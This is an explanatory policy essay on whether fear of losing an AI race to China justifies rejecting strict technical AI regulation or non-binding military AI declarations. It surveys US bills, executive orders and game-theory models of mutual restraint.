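# The AI race argument against strict technical regulation, and why states decline non-binding declarations on military AI

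## Technical rules, the AI race and non-binding declarations: the background

Many officials and companies hold that a country that strictly limits how developers build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems will fall behind a rival that does not. The competitiveness argument is that states should therefore avoid strict AI rules. In the United States, the rival is China. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, an explainer for The Washington Post, ranked the competitiveness argument as the main one against regulation, ahead of doubts about Congress's competence and the view that fears of catastrophe are overblown.

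The AI race argument can explain why a state would resist a legally binding rule, but it has more trouble explaining why a state would decline a non-binding text. In September 2024, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul produced the Blueprint for Action, which creates no legal duty, and China declined to endorse it. At the February 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to endorse the next text, Pathways to Action. Neither document could stop a company from training a model or an army from buying a drone. If fear of losing a race were the whole explanation, a government should have had little reason to refuse either text. Either endorsing these texts has drawbacks that their legal status hides, or governments refuse them for reasons that have little to do with the race.

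### Rules on the system and rules on its use

Technical regulation sets rules for the AI system itself, such as limits on training and capability, required tests, and human control that the designer must build in. Use-based regulation sets rules for particular applications or harms, whatever system is used. A ban on discriminatory hiring software, for example, is use-based. It applies equally to a simple scoring formula and to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time).

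American legislators have written both rules that address particular harms and technical rules for AI development. The SAFE KIDS Act is an example of the first. Its sponsors point to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to the office of Sen. John Curtis in *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*. State laws on the development of frontier models are examples of the second. They cover training requirements, standards for evaluating models, and conditions of release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026, would have overridden these state laws for three years.

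Transparency duties are less demanding than technical regulation. They require a developer to disclose its practices but leave it free to choose most of them. The leading American case is California's Senate Bill 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined a year after its passage. The federal draft of June 2026, described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have imposed much the same duties. A large developer would have had to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and post any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it would have had to publish a report covering intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and outsiders' role in those assessments. It would also have had to report critical safety incidents in confidence.

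Liability rules make developers pay for damage their systems cause, without prescribing tests or documents. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, relied on liability. The fight over it influenced later state bills in California, New York and Michigan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

The competitiveness argument is stronger against some technical rules than others. Publishing a report takes some staff time and may reveal a trade secret. A mandatory test can take weeks. A limit on capability restricts what competitors are supposedly racing to develop. An objection to "regulation" in general is therefore hard to assess unless the objector specifies which rule they mean.

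### From voluntary tests to limits on growth

The mildest technical measure is voluntary testing before release. The federal reviews of new frontier models under a June 2026 executive order are voluntary, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted. A broader voluntary scheme followed in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation, built on independent audits and internal controls. Under deadlines set since then, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI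 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other campaign groups argued in a letter to the Senate that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than the industry.

Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would partly or fully establish strict technical regulation. They are Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to a release carried by Targeted News Service; and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and finds that each includes a new regulator in the Commerce Department,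 a regime for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones, but they differ in other respects.

The SAFE AI Act draft has the clearest requirement for mandatory testing. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal deployment, and the models would have to meet government standards. The other two bills leave testing to independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards, though it also includes the power to block models.

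A licensing rule goes further than a testing rule because the developer may not release a model until somebody approves it, whereas a testing rule lets the developer release unless somebody intervenes. The MONITOR Act would create such a licence. Hashim and colleagues add that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That comparison blurs the line between voluntary review and licensing, since a review that is voluntary on paper can work as a permit if no company is willing to release a model without it.

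Limits on training, or on how fast capabilities may grow, are stricter still. The draft SAFE AI Act is the first bill of this kind. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body for AI testing and standards, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a much lighter proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors.

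Limits of this kind are easy to confuse with thresholds. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations are a measure of compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. A developer that crosses this threshold comes under the Act but may continue training, whereas a cap would require it to stop.

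*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted only seven weeks from the June discussion draft to the first FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer, Maloy. Unlike the June draft, none of the three would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act's draft also brings back liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. Its weak point is that most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost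 at once.

A requirement for human control in weapons comes at the end of the scale, though it fits awkwardly there because it applies only to weapons and so is narrower than a limit on training. It belongs there because it slows a weapon somewhat every time a soldier uses it, whereas a developer passes a test once. A current example is a draft under discussion among members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty whose members decide by consensus. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, traces how most states there came to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They disagree on what it adds. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross say the laws of war already implicitly require such control. The United States treats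 the phrase as useful guidance on how to comply with those laws. India and Israel asked whether the requirement would apply at every stage, from design to use. It would be technical regulation if it applied at the design stage, but if it applied only at the moment of use, it would be an instruction to commanders and require no change to the weapon.

### What "the race" can mean

Politicians speak of a single AI race, though they may have different contests in mind. President Trump has said that the United States must "win AI". Sen. Ted Cruz spoke specifically about weapons: "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Phillips quotes both men under the same heading.

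The AI race includes several contests, and a country could lead in one and trail in another. One is to build the most capable model. Another is to have the systems that businesses, governments and the public use most widely, at home and abroad. International meetings on AI have drifted towards this second concern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. A third contest is to make the strongest military use of AI, which takes much more than a good model. An army has to buy systems, connect them to its sensors and weapons, train people to work with them and trust the result in combat.

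A rule can matter a great deal in one AI race and hardly at all in another, depending on whether countries are competing for the best model, for adoption or for military strength. A limit on the growth of capabilities directly affects the race for the best model. Requiring approval before release delays the product that customers see, so it affects adoption first. The company may meanwhile hold a stronger model in its laboratory, unless the rule also covers internal use, as the SAFE AI Act draft does. A law on children's chatbots affects adoption in one market and has no obvious effect on the other two races. A requirement for human control in weapons affects military strength but not consumer products. Anyone who says that a rule would lose the race needs to explain which race they mean and how the rule would slow the country down in it.

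### Regulating companies and restraining armies

When a government regulates civilian AI, it regulates companies rather than itself. It can inspect and fine them, and it can change a rule that proves too burdensome. The immediate loss falls on the companies, and the country loses only if foreign competitors gain from the delay the rule causes.

In the military case, the government restrains its own forces. It writes the rule, carries it out and judges its own compliance, mostly in secret. An adversary cannot inspect a defence ministry's software, so verification, meaning one state's checks that another is keeping a commitment, is much harder than a regulator's audit of a company. The feared loss is also much graver, because a state risks slower decisions in a war rather than a smaller share of a market.

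The United Nations handles civilian and military AI separately. Its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance cover only non-military uses, as Bruun and colleagues point out, while autonomous weapons and other military AI have their own resolutions and meetings. But a model trained for office work may also help an intelligence analyst, so a limit on training civilian models would also affect armed forces that use the same suppliers.

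When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI for a report published in June 2025, 31 states replied. Many wanted use-based regulation, with rules based on how armed forces apply AI rather than on the technology itself. But the report also records calls for built-in guardrails, traceability and clear operational limits, several of which are properties of a system. The states that replied are a small, self-selected sample of the UN's members.

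### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratification after signature. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. A party that breaks it commits a legal wrong against the others, even where no court can hear the case. A new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would be such a treaty. Because the CCW works by consensus, a single member can block a protocol, which is why supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) negotiated those treaties elsewhere.

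The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by vote, so no single state can block one. A resolution is only a recommendation to governments, and a state that votes yes has no legal duty to follow it. However, the Assembly can give instructions to the UN itself. In its December 2025 resolution on military AI, it decided to convene three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, which did not require the consent of the states that had voted no. A state that votes against a resolution may therefore be objecting to the process it starts as much as to the principles it states.

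A political declaration, or non-binding declaration, has no legal force and usually no mechanism for monitoring or enforcing it. Examples include the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of 2023 and the outcome texts of the REAIM summits. A government endorses such a text by publicly stating its support and letting the organisers add the country's name to the list of endorsers. No parliament needs to ratify the text, and a later government can withdraw without formal notice. A country can also send a delegation to a summit without endorsing the text. Diplomats sometimes call these commitments "politically binding", meaning that other governments will expect the endorser to keep its word and may criticise it if it does not.

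Rivals can still make commitments of this weight. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 compete hard with one another. But they were subject to a government that could reward them for signing or legislate if they refused, whereas no authority above the United States and China could do either.

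## The case against strict rules: a rival would take the lead

With no authority above the United States and China, each government has to judge for itself whether a strict rule at home would leave it exposed. American opponents of such rules often give their answer in a few words. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported. In full, the argument has four premises:

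1. The country that leads in AI will gain large and lasting economic and military power.
2. Strict technical regulation slows the country that adopts it.
3. The rival will not slow down in return.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules would prevent.

If all four are true, a state that regulates strictly on its own loses power to its rival and gains too little safety to justify the loss.

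### The premises in their strongest form

Sen. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said of the AI race that "the winner will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). A lead would matter much less if competitors could erase it in a year. One reason to expect a lasting lead is that other countries build their hospitals, ministries and power grids on the leader's systems and then find it hard to switch. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, made this case in a filing to the White House. He predicted that China would spread its AI systems through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of foreign infrastructure loans, much as it had spread Huawei's equipment.

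Opponents of strict rules argue that they slow a country down. Vice President Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it is taking off. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in American state legislatures by March 2025 and argued that complying with so many different laws would slow developers. He added that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden would fall mainly on the American ones.

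The case against strict rules holds that China would not slow down if the United States did. According to PBS, Cruz told his committee that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lehane argued that an authoritarian state can quickly bring together data, energy and talent, and that it is unlikely to respect other countries' copyright when it trains its models.

The last premise compares two dangers, and those who hold it describe the danger of defeat in political terms. Lehane contrasted AI built on democratic principles with "autocratic, authoritarian AI", and Vance said that authoritarian regimes already use AI for surveillance and propaganda. A stronger version of the premise is that the lead itself provides safety. If Chinese developers will build a model that can break into computer networks whatever the United States does, an American rule cannot prevent the danger and can only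 change who has the model first. In *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, a Washington Post analysis of July 2026, Duncan notes that a lead in cybersecurity gives governments and businesses time to strengthen their defences before such models become widely available. A rule that shortened the lead would leave them less time to do so.

A careful defender of the argument does not have to say that a rule would certainly lose the race. Let Δp be the amount by which the rule raises the chance that the rival takes the lead, and L the harm of that outcome. Let Δr be the amount by which the rule lowers the chance of an AI disaster, and H the harm of the disaster. The argument then tells a government to reject the rule whenever

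Δp × L > Δr × H.

Suppose a government thinks defeat and disaster would be equally bad, and that a rule would raise the chance of defeat by five percentage points. The rule is worth having only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than five points. Nobody can measure these quantities with any confidence, but even a small risk of losing the lead can outweigh a rule's benefits if the loss would be grave enough. By the same reasoning, a rule can be worth that risk if it prevents a grave enough disaster.

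The conclusion needs all four premises, so a critic has to refute only one. If a lead brings only a brief advantage that competitors soon copy, slower development means some lost sales, which a government can weigh like any other cost of regulation. If a particular rule does not slow developers, the race is no reason to refuse it. If the rival would also hold back, refusing to regulate loses a chance of mutual restraint. And if uncontrolled AI would be at least as bad as defeat, a government might reasonably accept second place. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, fears that models will soon exceed human control. That danger would not depend much on which country built them, and Superville and Tang report that Coxon wants the United States and China to slow down together.

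The size of the slowdown matters too. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, warned in June 2026 that overregulation could lose the United States a lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On his estimate, a 90-day review before each release would use up between a third and a half of the lead in released models, and a 30-day review between a ninth and a sixth. A fixed wait does not accumulate, however. If every model comes out 30 days late, released models stay 30 days behind where they would have been, while the laboratory goes on training the next one. The gap widens only if the wait also delays later research, for instance because a company needs the revenue from one model to build another. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would reduce the lead much more, because the country loses more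 ground every month that the limit slows it down.

### Why technical rules draw more opposition

Unlike a use-based rule, which affects one market, a technical rule affects everything a model can do, including uses that worry nobody. Google pointed out in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also a filing to the White House, that autocorrect does not carry the same risks as a healthcare application in an emergency room. It asked the government to regulate specific applications, mostly through each sector's existing rules, and to oppose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of the underlying models.

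Rules on using AI and rules on training it also affect foreign competition differently. A rule on how hospitals use AI applies whether the hospital buys an American or a Chinese system, so it gives neither supplier an advantage in the domestic market. A rule on training applies only to developers the government can reach, most of which are domestic. For someone worried about the race, this is probably the best reason to prefer rules on use.

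Technical rules often depend on fixed thresholds, which quickly become outdated. Google reported that the compute needed for training had historically doubled every six months. At that pace, the largest model in two years would use sixteen times the compute of today's largest. If a law set its threshold at today's maximum to cover a handful of frontier models, it would by then cover many ordinary ones. A threshold can also miss the models it was meant to cover. Lehane noted that developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more compute when it runs, which a count of training operations leaves out. Google preferred technical standards to numbers in law because experts can revise standards faster. A legislature could also let an agency update the number, but companies would then be less certain what the law required.

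Requiring approval before release delays every new model. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported a voluntary federal review but accepted that a 90-day window puts participating laboratories at a real disadvantage, because they release models later than laboratories that do not take part. They also asked whether CAISI, the federal testing body, could keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Use-based rules seldom create such a queue because most enforcement comes after release.

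Regulators also often know less than developers about the systems they would have to judge. Chinese internet regulators knew little about how algorithms worked when they first sat down with companies in 2022, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). They learned a good deal from years of meetings and test results, and enforcement became more reasonable. Sheehan's account suggests that this ignorance is mostly a problem at the start, but that is still serious for anyone who believes the next few years will decide the race. In some areas, however, the government knows more. Google itself wanted it to evaluate frontier models for nuclear, biological and cybersecurity risks, where federal agencies have expertise that companies lack.

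Use-based rules restrain only people who obey them. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Hacking was already a crime, and one more rule on use would be unlikely to stop someone willing to commit it. A government worried about such a model has to look at the model itself or at who can get it. According to OPB's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Mythos alarmed officials enough that the White House, which had sought to minimise regulation, backed some safety measures.

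### Speed and human control in combat

The military form of the argument concerns delays of seconds rather than months. Suppose a missile flies at one kilometre a second and a ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. The crew has 20 seconds to respond. An officer who takes ten seconds to read the display and approve the shot uses half that time, and if a dozen missiles arrive together, the officer has to approve a dozen shots. Navies faced this problem decades ago. The Phalanx gun on American warships has an automatic mode that tracks and fires at incoming missiles without a separate order for each one.

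If AI brings the same time pressure to drone swarms and air combat, the side whose systems detect, decide and fire first may destroy the other side's weapons before they can respond. Only the side that keeps to a requirement for human approval would then lose ships and lives because of it, and an army that loses the opening battle for that reason may be unable to recover. When Cruz said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, he assumed that somebody will build them.

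The military disadvantage of human control depends on what the human has to approve. A commander who authorises a system to shoot down any missile that enters a defined area during the next hour has exercised some control without delaying any shot. Having to approve each target would be a serious handicap in missile defence but almost none in an attack on a bridge that planners chose days earlier. A fast weapon that mistakes an airliner for a bomber, or opens fire in a crisis that both governments were trying to end, may also do its own side more damage than a slower weapon would. The military argument is therefore strong against a rule that a human must approve every shot, and much weaker against human control in general. The wording under discussion in the CCW, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", leaves room for human control without approval of every shot.

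### The argument in American policy, 2025–2026

Vance set out the argument in a speech in Paris in February 2025, early in Trump's second term. He told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He credited America's open regulatory environment for its lead and predicted that the United States would receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2028. He also criticised European law, saying the cost of complying with the EU's data protection rules had led some smaller firms to block European users. Associated Press' *JD Vance Rails Against 'Excessive' AI Regulation in a Rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that the United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

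A month later, companies sent the White House their proposals for its AI Action Plan. Lehane asked for federal law to override state laws on the security of frontier models, and for a voluntary partnership that would protect its members from liability. He named California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of the state laws he meant. Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. But Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found that the largest American developers disagreed about both regulation and how to hold off China.

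Cruz promoted the argument in Congress with a hearing on winning the AI race on 8 May 2025. When he announced the hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*. He called even standards a "code word for regulation", the privacy association IAPP reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow America down, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* Two years earlier, he had embraced calls for AI regulation at another Senate hearing, according to Tech Policy Press.

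The boldest proposal of that spring was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans put into a budget bill in May. Under the Senate's June version, states that enforced AI regulations would lose access to a $500 million broadband programme, according to CIO Dive. At the time, Sacks was warning technology leaders that China was only three to six months behind. The moratorium treated rules on chatbots for children the same as rules on training, so the race could justify only part of it. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

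In May 2026, Trump used this argument against even a mild, voluntary measure. After Mythos, officials had drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

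Accounts partly differ on who changed Trump's mind. Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The news site Semafor reported that the three persuaded the White House to drop the order, but PYMNTS noted that Musk publicly denied pressing for that. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If that source is right, Trump might have made the same decision without the race argument, which was the reason given publicly.

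Sacks reportedly objected that a voluntary review could become a mandatory licence in practice, slow American developers and give China the lead. This stretches the case against strict rules a long way, because the draft order imposed no duty on any company and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The only harm to America's position in the race lay in what the review might later become. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that the administration was treating voluntary measures as the most it would accept rather than as a starting point. They also warned that without an orderly process, the government would probably overreact after the first serious AI-enabled attack.

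Trump signed a thinner version on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days. The order counts those days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", which could come before public release, the date that press and legal summaries use. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process to assess their cyber capabilities. Like the earlier draft, the order bars anyone from reading it as authority for a licence. It attributes America's lead to both the industry's talent and the government's refusal to overregulate, without showing how much each contributed. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing models, since that would have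 "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Events that summer gave Sacks's objection some support. By late July, Duncan reported, officials who were worried about hackers had delayed the public release of the latest American models by several weeks, while Chinese developers brought out a series of strong new ones. Sacks complained of bans on data centres, state rules and plans for new agencies to approve frontier models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a somewhat different complaint in *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026), blaming arbitrary federal decisions, 1,800 state bills and the lack of any statute from Congress. A clear law might suit a critic like Thierer better than a voluntary system with unwritten rules.

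Trump's remark in September came a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Trump said some guardrails were possible but named none, and he suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", provided that the country did not lose its edge over China. Sacks replied, perhaps as a taunt, that the companies set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But by Sacks's own account of the race, Chinese developers would carry on if American companies did so, and the United States would lose as much ground as it would under a law.

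### Who gains from the argument

Many people who make the argument would profit if governments accepted it. Lehane's proposals would have spared OpenAI the cost of state laws, reduced its liability and protected its freedom to train on copyrighted work. The company would benefit from these changes even if it had no Chinese competitors. Google asked that developers not bear responsibility when customers misuse their models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents business, praised Cruz's stand against "heavy-handed regulation" on the day of his hearing. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build frontier models, and Sacks invests in technology.

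Companies can also have a commercial interest in regulation. Vance told his Paris audience that whenever a large established company requests safety rules, they should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A long review costs a company with thousands of employees relatively little but might put a start-up out of business. A cynic could attribute Anthropic and OpenAI's support for the May 2026 order to self-interest as easily as Meta's opposition, so self-interest cannot show which position is right.

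A speaker's interest does affect how far to trust claims that nobody else can check. Developers know better than anyone how long a review would delay a model, and they have a motive to exaggerate. The motive hardly matters for claims that outsiders can check, such as how many weeks a release slipped or how Chinese and American models score on the same test. Another test is whether a company stands by the argument when doing so would cost it money. In the filing where it warned of a global AI competition, Google objected to the Biden administration's AI export rules, which were meant to keep advanced chips away from China. It said the rules placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. Google could fairly answer that selling widely abroad helps the United States win the race for adoption, but that race is different from the one to build the most capable model.

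## The strategic logic: when does holding back make sense?

People who profit from the race argument may still be right, so the argument should be tested regardless of who makes it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one way to do this. It can show which beliefs about the danger of AI and the size of a country's lead would justify refusing a rule, but not whether those beliefs are true.

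### One state deciding alone

If the rival will behave the same way whatever the state decides, a rule is worth having when it prevents more expected harm (probability times severity) from accidents than it adds from losing the lead.

Suppose, for illustration, that a testing rule cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 6%, and that an accident would do 100 units of harm. The rule also raises the chance of losing the lead from 20% to 25%, and losing it would do 30 units of harm. The rule prevents 0.04 × 100 = 4 units of expected harm and adds 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the state should adopt it. If losing the lead would do more than 80 units of harm, the state should reject the rule, because the added expected harm would exceed 0.05 × 80 = 4. Two officials who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about the rule if one of them thinks losing the lead would be almost as bad as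 a serious accident.

The accident risk has to include accidents abroad, since a dangerous system built there may do as much harm as one built at home. A rule that lets a careless rival take the lead therefore restores some of the risk it removes. Suppose a leading rival would be 20 percentage points more likely to cause an accident than the home country. The extra 5% chance that the rival leads then adds one point of accident risk. The rule cuts the risk by three points instead of four, and its benefit falls to 3, which is still twice its downside.

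A real rival may also react, either by adopting a similar rule, so that neither country falls behind, or by speeding up to exploit the delay. Each state then has to think about what the other will do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Take two states, Home and Rival, that each choose whether to regulate AI strictly. The first number in each cell is Home's payoff and the second is Rival's, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this:

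| | Rival regulates | Rival does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Home regulates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Home does not regulate** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rival regulates, Home gets 3 by regulating and 4 by free-riding on Rival's restraint. If Rival does not regulate, Home gets 0 by regulating and 1 by not regulating. Home does better without rules in both cases, and so does Rival, so they end up with 1 each when both could have had 3. This is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gains by betraying the other, but both would be better off if both kept silent.

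The stag hunt differs in one number: the free-rider gets 2 instead of 4.

| | Rival regulates | Rival does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **Home regulates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Home does not regulate** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Home now prefers to regulate if Rival does, because 3 is more than 2, but it still prefers not to regulate if Rival does not. There are two stable outcomes, one where both states regulate and one where neither does. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria because neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. The game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

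The two games require different kinds of diplomacy. In the prisoner's dilemma, Home scores one point lower on average if it regulates, however confident it is that Rival will regulate too. A promise from Rival therefore doesn't change Home's best choice, and only a penalty or reward that alters the payoffs can produce restraint. In the stag hunt, Home should regulate if it thinks Rival is more than 50% likely to regulate, so a promise that Home believes may be enough.

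### Why a shared accident changes the game

A free-rider's payoff falls if its own recklessness can hurt it. A country whose developers lose control of a dangerous system suffers along with everyone else, whereas a country that wins a market by underpricing its exports keeps what it wins. A country deciding whether to race therefore has to subtract the risk of losing control from what it hopes to gain. If the free-rider's payoff then falls below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

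Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out where one game turns into the other. In their model, one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance falls to x. Hurrying by either country imposes a cost c on both, which represents catastrophic risk. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

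(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, hurrying alone is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, so any shared cost above 2 makes mutual care stable. The total value of AGI does not appear in the condition. What counts is how much better it is to be first than second, and how far haste improves the odds.

The model assumes that one hasty country creates as much danger as two. Once Rival hurries, Home cannot reduce the danger by holding back, so mutual racing stays stable however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one. Some restraint would then make sense even against a rival that showed none.

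*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a similar condition as a probability. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and q the chance of that happening. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so a mutual pause is stable once q exceeds W / (W + D). If losing control is as bad as winning safely is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

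The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash pointed out that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them and still retaliate if attacked. Those who fear AGI most believe that building it is the same act as firing it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

Ash's fear of defeat affects how much reassurance a state needs before it pauses, though it does not appear in the formula, because a state that builds alone does not lose. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should pause once it is 44% sure that its rival will. If defeat is five times as bad as victory is good, the state needs to be 71% sure. The game is still a stag hunt, but fear of defeat makes it harder to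 reach the better outcome, in which both states pause.

Some people may not want mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players each earn 2 points a round and two safe players each earn 1. On those points alone, both would rather race, a situation called deadlock. But unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk passes about 13%. Someone who thinks the real-world danger is below the equivalent threshold has no reason to want a deal, even one the rival would keep.

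*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma by making a different assumption about what states want. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In its model, domination by a rival is an immediate threat and loss of control is a distant one, so each state cuts safety work to the minimum. Leaders may well think this way, but the formula leaves out accidents, so it cannot show that they should. Even under this formula, a deal is possible. If states give equal weight to their own capability and their rival's, both can slow down by the same amount without losing any security.

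### The security dilemma

In a stag hunt, fear can start a race that neither state wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, the security dilemma, in 1978. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in reply. Abraham and colleagues note that the problem is worst when other states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With AI the two are often hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in an enemy's.

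A model's abilities are also hard to assess from outside, because satellites cannot photograph them as they can missiles and aircraft. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that rivals are therefore likely to disagree about who is stronger and to fear that the balance of power is shifting. Each may then read the other's ordinary commercial progress as an attempt to gain control.

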